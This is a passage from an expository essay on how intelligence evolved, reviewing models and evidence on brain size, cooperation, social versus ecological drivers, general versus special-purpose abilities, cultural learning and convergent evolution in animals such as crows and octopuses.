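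Even a larger brain that animals can sustain leaves them all with less spare food once it has spread. If two smaller-brained animals share 100 units of food, each gets 50 and has 15 left after meeting its needs. Two larger-brained animals also get 50 each, but have only 5 left. A further enlargement that used another 10 units and again won 60 per cent of the food would still spread, because the first animal to have it would have 5 units left while its rival starved. But once both animals had it, each would need 55 units and get 50, so the same food would support fewer animals. Selection does not prevent this, because only fitness relative to competitors matters.

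### Partners

Cooperation creates a different kind of problem. If several herders share a pasture, each gains by grazing more animals, although all lose if the grass runs out. The group can punish overgrazing, but each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one such dilemma usually produces another. For example, a society that hires watchmen must then find someone to supervise them. So partners can generate an autocurriculum too.

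McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested whether dilemmas of this sort could select for larger brains. They simulated populations of 50 players, each with a small artificial neural network that decided when to cooperate. Every player met every other in repeated rounds of one of two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means paying to help the other player, as in sharing food. In the snowdrift game, both players enjoy what either one achieves. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (2016) gives the usual story, in which two people are stuck in a car behind a snowdrift and either can get out and shovel. Each would prefer the other to do it, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. A player received these points per round:

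| Player's move and opponent's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Player defects, opponent cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Player cooperates, opponent defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

If two players meet only once, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma always earns one point more than cooperating, so cooperation disappears. In the snowdrift game, each player scores higher by doing the opposite of the other, and cooperation settles at roughly a quarter of all moves. Repetition changes both games because players can respond to what their partners did in earlier rounds.

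Each player had a network that received the player's own payoff and the opponent's payoff from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Between input and output, the network could have up to ten computing nodes and up to ten nodes that stored the previous state of a computing node, which gave it a memory of earlier rounds. A player with none of these nodes always cooperated or always defected. Mutations added and removed nodes and changed the strength of the connections. A player's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for the number of nodes, and players reproduced in proportion to fitness. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations.

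Many of the strategies that evolved resembled ones already known to game theorists. Some players copied their opponent's last move, often forgiving one defection before retaliating. Others repeated whatever had recently scored well, but switched to permanent defection against opponents that almost never cooperated. False cooperators began by cooperating and then started to defect. These strategies need more nodes than unconditional ones, and selection for larger networks was strongest around when cooperation was rising above its level in one-off games. Players that could distinguish cooperators from defectors gained the most at those times, because they could cooperate with the former and avoid exploitation by the latter.

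Complex strategies also strengthened selection for complexity. In the snowdrift game, selection favoured larger networks more strongly as responsive strategies became more common, although the correlations were modest (about 0.2). In the prisoner's dilemma this happened only when more than half of all moves were cooperative, with correlations of about 0.55 for strategies that copied the opponent and 0.32 for those that repeated moves that had scored well. Below that level the correlations were slightly negative, since a strategy that rewards cooperators can't do well when there are hardly any.

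However, the simulated populations went through cycles as well as evolving larger networks. When cooperation became common enough, players that always cooperated did well without the fitness penalty of a large network, and they spread. Defectors then exploited them, cooperation collapsed, and judging partners became useful again. Larger networks didn't make the populations more cooperative on average. They were associated with somewhat less cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and with wider swings in cooperation in both games.

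McNally and colleagues therefore show that cooperation between partners who might cheat can make the benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks, without assuming that intelligence is beneficial. They do not show that this leads to general intelligence. The networks had at most 20 internal nodes and only ever played one game, and their size measured their potential for complex behaviour rather than how wisely they behaved. The model also needs partners that are not close relatives. High relatedness can make unconditional cooperation spread through the whole population, so that individuals no longer need to judge their partners. This fits ants, which cooperate extensively and have tiny brains.

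In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) gave simulated agents the ability to infer what others believe and want, and had them cooperate with those they judged to be like themselves. Cooperation evolved, which suggests that understanding other minds makes cooperation possible. But because the researchers supplied this ability, the study does not show that cooperation would have produced it.

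### Company or fruit

According to the social-brain hypothesis, group life selected for large brains because an animal in a group has to keep track of friends, rivals and their relationships with each other. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Robin Dunbar, who reported that monkey and ape species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that supports much of perception and planning.

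The main rival to the social intelligence hypothesis is the ecological hypothesis, that large brains evolved for finding and processing food. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) reviews both. Spider monkeys, which live on fruit that is available only briefly and in hard-to-predict places, have larger brains for their size than howler monkeys, which eat leaves that grow everywhere. Grey-cheeked mangabeys seem to remember where they saw unripe fruit and to consider the weather since then when deciding whether to go back. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues reanalysed the primate data in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*.

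That did not end the dispute. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found that both factors mattered, using methods that separate adaptation from resemblance due to shared ancestry. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet predicted primate brain size more consistently than sociality, which had some support, while in carnivores the best predictor was home range size. Ashton and colleagues reported that among 1,200 bird species, larger brains were more common in more variable environments, and mating system made no difference.

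Researchers disagree partly because they measure brain size differently. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses and found that sociality is associated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, and diet with brain size relative to the body. The drawback of relative size is that it also changes when body size does. In our own genus, Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, found that temperature was a major predictor of body size over the last million years. A change in climate could therefore alter a species' relative brain size even if the problems it had to solve stayed the same.

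The answer may also differ between parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) tested 11 social and ecological variables in primates. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicted the size of the whole brain and of both regions. Population density, a rough measure of social difficulty, mattered about as much as distance for the region at the very front of the brain, but much less for the whole brain. It had no significant effect on the other region.

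None of these correlations shows what caused what. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that brains may have grown for some other reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups or less stable environments. In Shultz and Dunbar's own causal analysis, neocortex size predicts group size. This fits Dunbar's view that a small neocortex limits the number of companions an animal can handle, but it fits equally well with the possibility that brains grew for another reason and larger groups followed.

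The diet and social-brain hypotheses overlap, because animals compete for food. A monkey that remembers where fruit will ripen benefits partly because other monkeys want it too. If it had the forest to itself, it could arrive late and still eat. So evidence for the diet hypothesis counts against the social-brain hypothesis in particular, but only weakly against the broader claim that competitors make the world harder.

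### Sixty, thirty, ten

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to avoid relying on correlations by calculating how large a brain should evolve under different conditions. Their model follows females who divide their energy between growing a brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy. A female can use her skills in four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. For each mixture of the four, González-Forero and Gardner used measurements of the human brain's energy use to work out which pattern of growth would leave the most descendants.

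The mixture that came closest to modern humans was 60 per cent ecological challenges, 30 per cent cooperative challenges, 10 per cent competition between groups, and almost no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed average of 1.31 kilograms.

These percentages are the shares of each kind of challenge in a person's life in the best-fitting version of the model. They do not measure how much each kind contributed to brain growth. Cooperation makes brains smaller in this model, because a female can rely on her partner's skills and save the energy needed to acquire her own. Naked mole rats fit this pattern, since they are the most specialized cooperative breeders among mole rats and have the smallest brains for their size. With ecological challenges alone, the model produces a brain of Neanderthal size, which is larger than ours.

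Competition between individuals doesn't produce human-sized brains and bodies in the model either. More competition leads to smaller brains or to large brains in bodies that are too small, depending on how quickly the returns to skill diminish. If competition is frequent enough, females stop investing in brains and bodies and reproduce early, because food is so hard to win from large-brained rivals that growing a better brain no longer gives a net benefit. The two animals sharing 100 units of food had the same problem. Arms races between groups can also start, but they end in cycles or collapse rather than in stable large brains.

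Three adjustable shares can match two numbers (adult brain and body weight) fairly easily, so this fit is weaker evidence than it may seem. The same mixture also gave roughly the right ages for childhood, adolescence and adulthood, which is better evidence, although it was less accurate about brain growth in early childhood. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) notes that the human pattern of growing the brain first is puzzling, because it keeps children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than the young of other apes. A model that reproduces this pattern explains something that a correlation with group size does not.

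González-Forero and Gardner's result conflicts with that of McNally and colleagues largely because each depends partly on what brains can do in the model. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, partners provide extra skill, and nobody has to remember who cheated. In McNally and colleagues' model, brains are useful only for judging partners, and there is no food to find. González-Forero has acknowledged that his model leaves out managing relationships and manipulating information, but replies that human-sized brains evolve in it anyway. This shows that such social skills may be unnecessary for brains to reach that size, but it doesn't show that they played no part in how human brains actually evolved.

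Human-sized brains evolve in the model only if young people who have already learned a lot can still benefit greatly from learning more. An animal that learns by itself presumably soon runs out of useful discoveries. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that humans kept benefiting because they could learn from the accumulated knowledge of others, though the model does not include culture itself. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* that culture was the main cause of brain growth and also made groups larger. On this view, other people increased the demand for intelligence mostly because they were worth learning from. Leibo and colleagues also propose that culture let human abilities accumulate, but neither proposal has direct evidence from the period when brains were growing.

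### Is the large brain a by-product?

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extends the model to follow evolution over time. Brain mass rises from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, starting from ancestors of roughly australopithecine size. González-Forero reports that selection acted directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, not on brain size. Brains grew because genes for larger brains also led to more follicles later in life. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe human brain size in the model as a "spandrel or by-product" of selection for fertility.

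In this model, a larger brain helps its owner reproduce, but only indirectly. González-Forero assumes that survival is constant and that the number of offspring depends directly only on follicles, so no other trait can be under direct selection. A larger brain supports more skills, the skills bring in more energy, and more energy later goes into follicles. When González-Forero counts these indirect effects, selection at first favours larger brains at every age.

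One could describe Darwin's wolves in the same way. If fitness depended directly only on litter size, and long legs affected litter size by bringing in food, long legs would be under no direct selection but would still spread because they helped wolves reproduce. In Sober's terms, there is selection for long legs. There also seems to be selection for brains in González-Forero's model, where the brain is much more like the heart's pumping than like its thump, which is a side effect.

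The model does show that the same direct selection can lead to very different brains. González-Forero obtains the brain and body sizes of seven species, our own and six extinct relatives or ancestors, by changing only the mixture of challenges, the returns to learning and the way partners combine their skills. The outcome also depends on the starting point. Small-bodied ancestors can evolve towards having no brain at all under the mixture that fits modern humans, but not under purely ecological challenges. González-Forero says that he has shown why the human brain could have evolved but has not established why it did.

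### Clever animals that live alone

Octopuses suggest that large brains don't require a complicated social life. Most species are largely solitary, and octopuses have no dominance hierarchy to climb or long-term partners whose favours they must remember. A typical octopus never meets its parents, since the mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, and it usually lives for only a year or two. Yet the common octopus has around 500 million neurons, and octopuses can learn to open containers and find their way through mazes. Among birds, the little owl is not social but has one of the largest forebrains relative to its whole brain, according to Ashton and colleagues.

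So group living isn't necessary for a fairly high degree of intelligence. But even a solitary octopus has to deal with other animals, because it hunts crabs that hide and flee, and fish, seals and eels hunt it. Its ancestors lost the heavy shell that protects most molluscs, and a common explanation for octopus intelligence is that, being soft and edible, they had to escape by hiding and improvising. Since predators and prey adapt, octopuses are evidence against the idea that intelligence requires companions, but not against the broader idea that other living things pose harder problems than rocks and weather do. Octopuses also haven't reached human-level intelligence, so a social life might still be necessary for that.

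### Magpies in large and small groups

Australian magpies allow a more direct test, because group size varies within a single species. Ashton and colleagues tested wild magpies near Perth from 14 groups of three to 12 birds. Four tasks measured whether the birds could hold back an impulse, learn which colour marked food, relearn when the colours switched, and remember where the food was. Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and those from larger groups did better overall. Differences in body size, food intake and fear of new objects could not explain this. Females that performed better also reproduced more successfully.

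This evidence is unusual, since few researchers have measured social life, cognitive performance and reproduction in the same wild animals. But it doesn't quite show that group life selects for intelligence. Ashton and colleagues tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest, and performance was connected with group size only as the birds grew older. This suggests that growing up among many companions trains a bird, whatever its genes. Selection could act on the ability to benefit from such training if that ability is partly inherited and if better performance causes females to raise more young, but the study establishes neither condition. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, also questions whether the common factor behind the four tasks is cognitive, since a more motivated bird might do better on all of them, and notes that the result rests on 56 birds.

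Later research on magpies in the same area supports the connection but complicates it. *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* (2025) again found an effect of group size at 300 days but not at 100 or 200. A young bird's own relationships predicted its performance better than the size of its group did. Fledglings did better if they responded to the calls of more companions or received aggression from more of them. The pattern is different in adults. *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* (2024) found that birds involved in fights with more group members learned more slowly, while birds that others attacked more often learned faster. Attacks might train a bird to read warning signs, or stress and temperament might affect both fighting and learning.

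Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026), in *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, asked whether dealings with outsiders have a similar effect. Magpies defend their territories all year, so they often have to judge how strong a neighbouring group is. Over more than 400 hours, the researchers recorded how often 89 adults met other groups and other species, and compared this with the birds' performance on four cognitive tasks. They found no relationship. Birds that met other groups more often did show a greater difference in their responses to recordings of three intruders and one intruder, so experience with rivals was linked to how birds responded to rivals but not to broader cognitive performance. The study covered only adults, so contact with outsiders might still matter while a bird is growing up.

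Blackburn and colleagues also report earlier evidence that magpies' performance on physical tasks, such as remembering where food is, does not correlate with performance on a social task that requires watching another bird. If these abilities are separate, companions that make a magpie cleverer may be improving several particular skills rather than a general ability to solve problems.

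## Why would selection favour general intelligence over special-purpose skills?

If a magpie's abilities are separate, selection could keep improving each of them without producing a general problem solver. A collection of good skills may be all that most animals need. Some evolutionary psychologists also doubt that selection could produce anything else, because it adapts animals to recurring situations, while general intelligence deals with new ones.

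### The novelty problem

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), Leda Cosmides and John Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence from improvisational intelligence. Dedicated intelligence solves a fixed set of problems well. For example, a desert ant can wander far in search of food and then walk home in a straight line. Improvisational intelligence solves new problems by using the details of the situation at hand, which is close to what Legg and Hutter mean by intelligence.

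Selection explains dedicated intelligence fairly easily. A gene becomes common if it helps its carriers over many generations and across most of the species' range, so selection builds responses to widespread, lasting conditions. Human colour vision, for example, corrects for the difference between noon light and evening light, but it fails under sodium street lamps because none of our ancestors had to see by them. Cosmides and Tooby ask how the same process could have built an ability to cope with new conditions in every area of life. This is harder to explain because conditions that have never occurred can't have affected how many descendants anyone had.

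Cosmides and Tooby add that generality requires a lot of computation. An animal that considers ten possible actions at each of six steps has a million plans to compare. If built-in preferences reduce the options to three per step, it has only 729. Special-purpose abilities are fast because they ignore almost everything, and the two conclude that the choice for evolved minds seems to be "general ineptitude or narrow competences".

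Yet improvising has large benefits. A hunter can invent a trap in an afternoon, while deer need many generations to evolve a defence against it. Cosmides and Tooby argue that this difference in speed helped people spread into new habitats and hunt many species to extinction. They doubt that social competition alone explains the ability to improvise, partly because some autistic people have great difficulty with social reasoning but reason very well about physical causes.

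Cosmides and Tooby tentatively propose that the mind bundles many dedicated abilities together. Each ability recognizes only familiar kinds of things, but a situation can be a new combination of them. One can think of a man as a heavy object, an animal, somebody's son and a person with false beliefs, and a plan that uses all four descriptions may fit nobody else. People also have to keep track of where a piece of information holds, since mushrooms that are edible here may have poisonous lookalikes three miles away. If this is right, people should improvise well with familiar elements and get stuck when the elements are new. They think this is what happens, but suspect that nobody has fully explained how improvisation evolved. In *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*, the psychologist David Geary (2026) still lists the advantage of coping with novelty among the basic questions about human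 evolution.

### What recurs in a new problem

Selection can fix a goal without fixing the method. *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003) gives the example of a hungry child, who may cry, copy an older child or work out a plan. Hunger recurs in every generation, and it stops when any of these methods works. Selection can therefore favour whatever gets food more often, including an ability that does so by methods no ancestor used. When the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, some ravens soon raised it by repeatedly pulling up a length of string and standing on it, a new sequence of movements that may each be innate.

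This explains how an animal can recognize success at something new, but it explains less well how the animal finds the solution. Hunger only narrows the search to plans related to food, and the animal still has to find the right one among them.

Chiappe and MacDonald also argue that an unstable climate made flexibility especially useful to our ancestors. They cite European pollen records showing that forest and cold steppe repeatedly replaced each other, sometimes within decades. In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), Satoshi Kanazawa instead assumes that the Pleistocene was a time of "extraordinary constancy and continuity" for hunter-gatherers on the African savanna. The pollen is better evidence than Kanazawa's assertion, although it comes from Europe and our ancestors spent most of the period in Africa.

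Since Kanazawa thinks life was mostly predictable, he treats general intelligence as one more special-purpose ability, for handling rare emergencies. In his examples, lightning sets fire to a tree near the camp, the worst drought in a century destroys the usual foods, or a flash flood separates a man from his band. If such emergencies happened often enough and differed each time, a mutation that helped its carriers reason would spread.

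The psychologist Kenneth Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, replies that this is contradictory, since a problem that happens "often enough" is not new. But a variant's benefits add up across all the events in which it helps, even if those events look nothing like each other. Suppose there are 500 kinds of emergency, each of which strikes one life in 1,000, and dealing with one well raises the number of offspring by 10 per cent. A skill for one kind of emergency raises average offspring by only 0.01 per cent, so it will disappear if its upkeep reduces offspring by 0.1 per cent. An ability to reason through all 500 kinds raises average offspring by 5 per cent, so it will spread even if its upkeep reduces offspring by 3 per cent. With the same upkeep, an ability that deals with each emergency only half as well raises average offspring by 2.5 per cent and will disappear. So the need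 for new problems to recur is not much of an obstacle to selection for general ability, which depends on how many rare problems there are and how much worse a general ability is than a special-purpose skill at each.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this tendency with a statistical factor called *g*. Kanazawa's theory predicts that people with high *g* are better at solving new problems but no better at problems our ancestors regularly faced, such as catching cheats.

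Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011), in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*, gave 112 students aged 16 to 18 rules of the form "if P, then Q" and asked which cards they would turn over to find out whether anyone had broken them. Some rules were arbitrary, such as one that diet soda must be in a purple container. Others concerned danger, such as wearing a wetsuit to surf in cold water, or social exchange, such as washing a motorcycle in return for borrowing it. The students did much better on danger and exchange, as one would expect if people have special skills for them. But general intelligence (*g*) correlated with accuracy on all three types of rule, at 0.25 for arbitrary rules, 0.36 for danger and 0.44 for exchange.

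The arbitrary problems may have the lowest correlation only because their scores were the least reliable. Correcting for the reliability of each set of problems gives correlations of about 0.36, 0.44 and 0.51. With or without the correction, *g* helps with familiar problems too, which contradicts Kanazawa. He could reply that motorcycles and written tests are new, but then hardly any test could count against his theory. We can't tell from this result which of the other theories is right. Kanazawa himself points out that Cosmides and Tooby's bundle also predicts a correlation between *g* and skill at familiar problems.

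Koenigshofer thinks such problems are not really new, because almost every problem involves causation, correlation between events and similarity. Lightning may strike a different tree each time, but fire still burns what it touches, water still puts it out, and this fire resembles earlier ones. Selection cannot build in the details that change from one generation to the next. On this view, it instead gave animals an innate expectation of these three relations, which helps with problems whose details are new in the way that hands, which evolved for grasping, help with driving a car.

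This seems the best explanation of how selection *could* favour a general ability, but it doesn't explain why selection would favour one over special-purpose abilities that need fewer resources. Fruit flies also live in a world of causes and similarities, yet selection in the egg-laying experiments improved their learning about only one kind of cue. Koenigshofer also claims to have solved the problem of too many possibilities, but an animal that knows a fire has some cause still has a great many possible causes to consider.

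### Counting habitats

In *Reward is enough* (2021), the AI researchers Silver, Singh and colleagues argue that an agent must learn from experience if the knowledge it might need exceeds what it can store. For example, a child may need to know about polar bears and building with ice if born in the Arctic, or about lions and building with mud if born in Africa. Some knowledge must still be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has time to learn.

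Suppose habitats differ in 20 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether the red berries are poisonous and whether the river floods in spring. That makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible habitats. If each generation lives in one of them at random, any particular habitat comes up about once in a million generations. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage in every habitat would take about 694 generations to go from rare to common. A variant with the same advantage in only one habitat would take more than 700 million generations, and chance would almost certainly eliminate it first.

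As the number of features grows, a list of instructions for every habitat also becomes too large for the genome to store. With 20 features, one yes-or-no instruction per habitat takes about a million bits, well within the human genome's roughly six billion. Each further feature doubles the list, and at 33 features it no longer fits. A learner doesn't need the list, because it only has to find out one fact per feature about the place where it lives.

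The difficulty is smaller than these figures suggest if the world is orderly. If an animal can see each feature, and the right response to one never depends on the others, 20 inherited rules cover all the habitats. As with the fruit flies, learning helps only with facts that change between generations but hold within a lifetime.

Even then, the learner need not be general. Twenty separate abilities, each able to learn one of the 20 facts, can together cope with all 1,048,576 habitats. Koenigshofer describes real abilities of this kind. Indigo buntings navigate by the star that marks north. Different stars mark north over thousands of years as the Earth's axis wobbles, so the birds inherit a tendency to look for the point around which the night sky turns, and each bird learns the current star for itself. Honeybees inherit the rule that the sun is in the east in the morning and in the west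 in the afternoon, and learn its exact path where they live. White-crowned sparrows inherit a rough template for song and learn the local dialect. All three species can cope with conditions that their ancestors never met, but each of these abilities is useful only for its own task.

General learning has a greater advantage over special-purpose skills when the right response depends on several features at once. Whether to cross a river may depend on how fast it is rising, who is waiting on the other side and whether the wood nearby floats. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so an animal would need many narrow learners to cover every way the features might interact. Silver and colleagues conjecture that the natural world is complex enough to require general learning, but nobody has measured how often our ancestors' reproduction depended on such combinations.

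### What a general agent has to contain

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must contain a world model, meaning information from which one can predict the likely results of each action. To produce such an agent, selection would therefore have to produce a world model.

The proof recovers this information from the agent's choices. Suppose a branch holds a squirrel's weight on 70 per cent of jumps, and the squirrel can pursue any goal we set it. We ask it to choose between the goal that the branch holds on more than *k* of 100 jumps and the goal that it holds on *k* or fewer. A squirrel that chooses well will prefer "more than *k*" when *k* is 69 or less and "*k* or fewer" when *k* is 70 or more. The value of *k* at which its choice changes reveals the probability to within about one percentage point,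 or about ten points if the goals cover ten jumps instead of 100. Longer goals require a more accurate model, and an agent that chooses less well may have a less accurate one.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can observe it fully. It doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, which may have no world model. Within these limits, it rules out a collection of reflexes that achieves long and varied goals without containing predictive information. It doesn't establish whether this information belongs to one general ability or to a bundle of narrow ones. It also doesn't show that selection requires generality, since a bunting can leave plenty of descendants without being able to pursue every goal we set it.

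### Do animals have a *g* factor?

If selection had favoured a general ability in many lineages, we might expect individual animals that do well on one cognitive test to do well on others, as people do. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* and found recent studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence. They called for further tests, particularly in primates, of whether the statistical factor in these studies measures general intelligence.

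In non-human animals, different measures of cognitive ability are only weakly correlated. Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of measures and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. A correlation of 0.185 means that performance on one measure accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in performance on another.

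Studies of single species often sound more impressive because they report how much of the variation one factor explains. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* gives a typical figure of about 40 per cent. But if every pair of tests in a set of *n* has the same correlation *r*, the main factor explains a share (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variation. With five tests, a correlation of 0.25 gives 40 per cent, and even no correlation gives 20 per cent. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that the main factor explains about half the variation in humans. With ten tests, that requires an average correlation of about 0.44.

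Small samples also weaken the evidence for a general factor in animals. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that studies looking for such a factor typically test fewer than 20 animals. In each of three such studies, between six and 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25. With 20 animals and two unrelated tests, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.44, positive or negative, about one time in 20.

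Results also differ between species. Flaim and Blaisdell report evidence for a general factor in pigeons, which is useful because researchers often give pigeons and primates similar tasks. But *A Modular Mind?* describes one study in which a single factor could not account for differences between individual chimpanzees, and another in which macaques and baboons differed in particular skills rather than in overall ability. It would be odd if pigeons had more general intelligence than chimpanzees, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests.

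Even a strong *g* factor would not settle whether animals have general intelligence. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any individual is. If every chimpanzee could solve the same wide range of problems equally well, their scores would not vary and researchers would find no *g*. Kaufman and colleagues also note that harmful mutations could impair many separate abilities at once, so a species with only special-purpose skills could have a *g* factor. Animal studies therefore give only weak support to the idea that selection commonly favours a general ability, but they don't rule it out.

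### Abilities borrowed from other people

Much of what makes humans general may come from knowledge passed down over generations rather than from individual brains. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and knew how to prepare it safely. The explorers ate plenty of nardoo without following all the steps, and grew weaker. Burke and Wills died, and their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha. The explorers presumably had brains as capable as those of the Yandruwandha, but lacked what the Yandruwandha had learned through many generations of trial and error.

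Henrich also describes experiments in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and causation, but far better at learning from a demonstration. Adults would easily beat chimpanzees at all of these, but they have had years to learn from other people. The comparison suggests that humans start with an unusual ability to copy others, and that they acquire much of their wider ability through it.

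Small differences in how reliably people copy techniques can have a large effect on how many techniques a population has. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *f* of the useful techniques it inherits and invents one more. The number of techniques then settles at 1/(1 − *f*), which is 10 if people keep 90 per cent and 100 if they keep 99 per cent, even though people are equally inventive in both cases.

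Culture can also produce skills that look as if selection built them. Burkart and colleagues argue that special-purpose abilities develop either automatically, with fixed content, or through learning and practice. Fluent reading is fast and hard to switch off, like an innate skill, but writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people's ancestors couldn't read until very recently. A general learner can therefore end up with many special-purpose skills, so finding such skills in adults doesn't show that selection built each of them.

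Selection for reproduction explains only part of human intelligence. It can explain why people are good at learning and copying, but techniques spread because people copy them, whether or not their inventors leave more descendants. Calculus, for example, spread even though neither Newton nor Leibniz had children. Brains clearly matter too, since chimpanzees raised in human homes learn far less than children do from the same surroundings.

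Burkart and colleagues find that the animal evidence supports a similar view, in which young animals build up useful skills with a lot of input from others. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' model of culture and brain growth, simulated individuals with larger brains can store more knowledge, whether they discover it or copy it, but they need more energy. In most conditions, brains and knowledge stop growing at a modest level. Both keep growing only in a narrow range of conditions, including very accurate copying. If humans developed general intelligence in this way, stronger selection for solving problems alone might have produced apes that were better at solving problems but never developed mathematics.

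## How often has intelligence evolved, and how much of it was luck?

Only humans have developed mathematics, but several distantly related animals make tools, remember where they hid food and solve problems that are new to them. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, is the best evidence that selection can produce that trait without unusual luck. We have no such evidence for human-level intelligence, because it has evolved only once.

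### Crows, elephants and octopuses

A captive crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube, without any training. Biologists later saw wild New Caledonian crows, the species Betty belonged to, bend twigs into hooks, so she may have inherited part of the skill. But wild crows also pass on patterns of tool use, and they deceive birds that might steal their stored food. Shulman and Bostrom give estimates of when our ancestors separated from those of crows and other clever animals:

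| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Some of their abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | About 6 million years ago | Making tools, learning from others |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Using tools, judging numbers, recognizing themselves in a mirror |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, hiding food and misleading thieves |
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Using tools, learning, signalling by sight |

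The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and nearly all of it must have evolved after their lineage separated from ours. Tool use is found in molluscs and birds as well as in apes, which we would not expect if evolving it from that worm required an accident that happens to one lineage in a billion. However, earthworms and nematodes descend from the same creature, so its descendants were not bound to become intelligent.

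Similar behaviour can also come from very different brains. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that do not easily extend to other tasks. An octopus brain might likewise have a design that would not produce a human-level mind however much it was enlarged. Or the shared ancestor might have had some lucky feature that made cleverness possible in all its descendants. Eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and many develop using the same regulatory genes, which were already in the common ancestor.

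Biologists can now partly check how much the common ancestor of birds and mammals contributed to their intelligence. Both groups process sights and sounds in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals much of it forms the layered neocortex, while in birds it consists mostly of clusters of cells, yet the circuits are wired in similar ways. In February 2025 *Science* published three papers on how this similarity arose. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, García-Moreno and colleagues), compared how these circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with equivalent jobs formed at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain depending on the species, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately.

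The other two papers found more features inherited from a common ancestor. Zaremba, Kaessmann and colleagues compared cell types and found that chickens share most kinds of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, but many of their excitatory neurons have diverged. Hecker, Aerts and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type, and found that some neurons in the bird pallium closely resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex. So selection seems to have built similar circuits twice, partly from inherited components. This makes it less likely that advanced cognition depends on one lucky circuit design, though the evolution of the inherited components could still have been luck.

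The evolution of neurons may have depended on luck. Shulman and Bostrom count nervous systems among the features that evolved only once. Some biologists now think that comb jellies, which are simple marine animals, evolved neurons separately, but others dispute this.

### One technological species

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rerunning the "tape of life" from an early point and concluded that "the chance becomes vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence" would evolve again (quoted in Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*). He thought that accidents, such as which groups survive a mass extinction, determine most of what comes later. The biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar argument, pointing out that only one of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth developed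 human intelligence.

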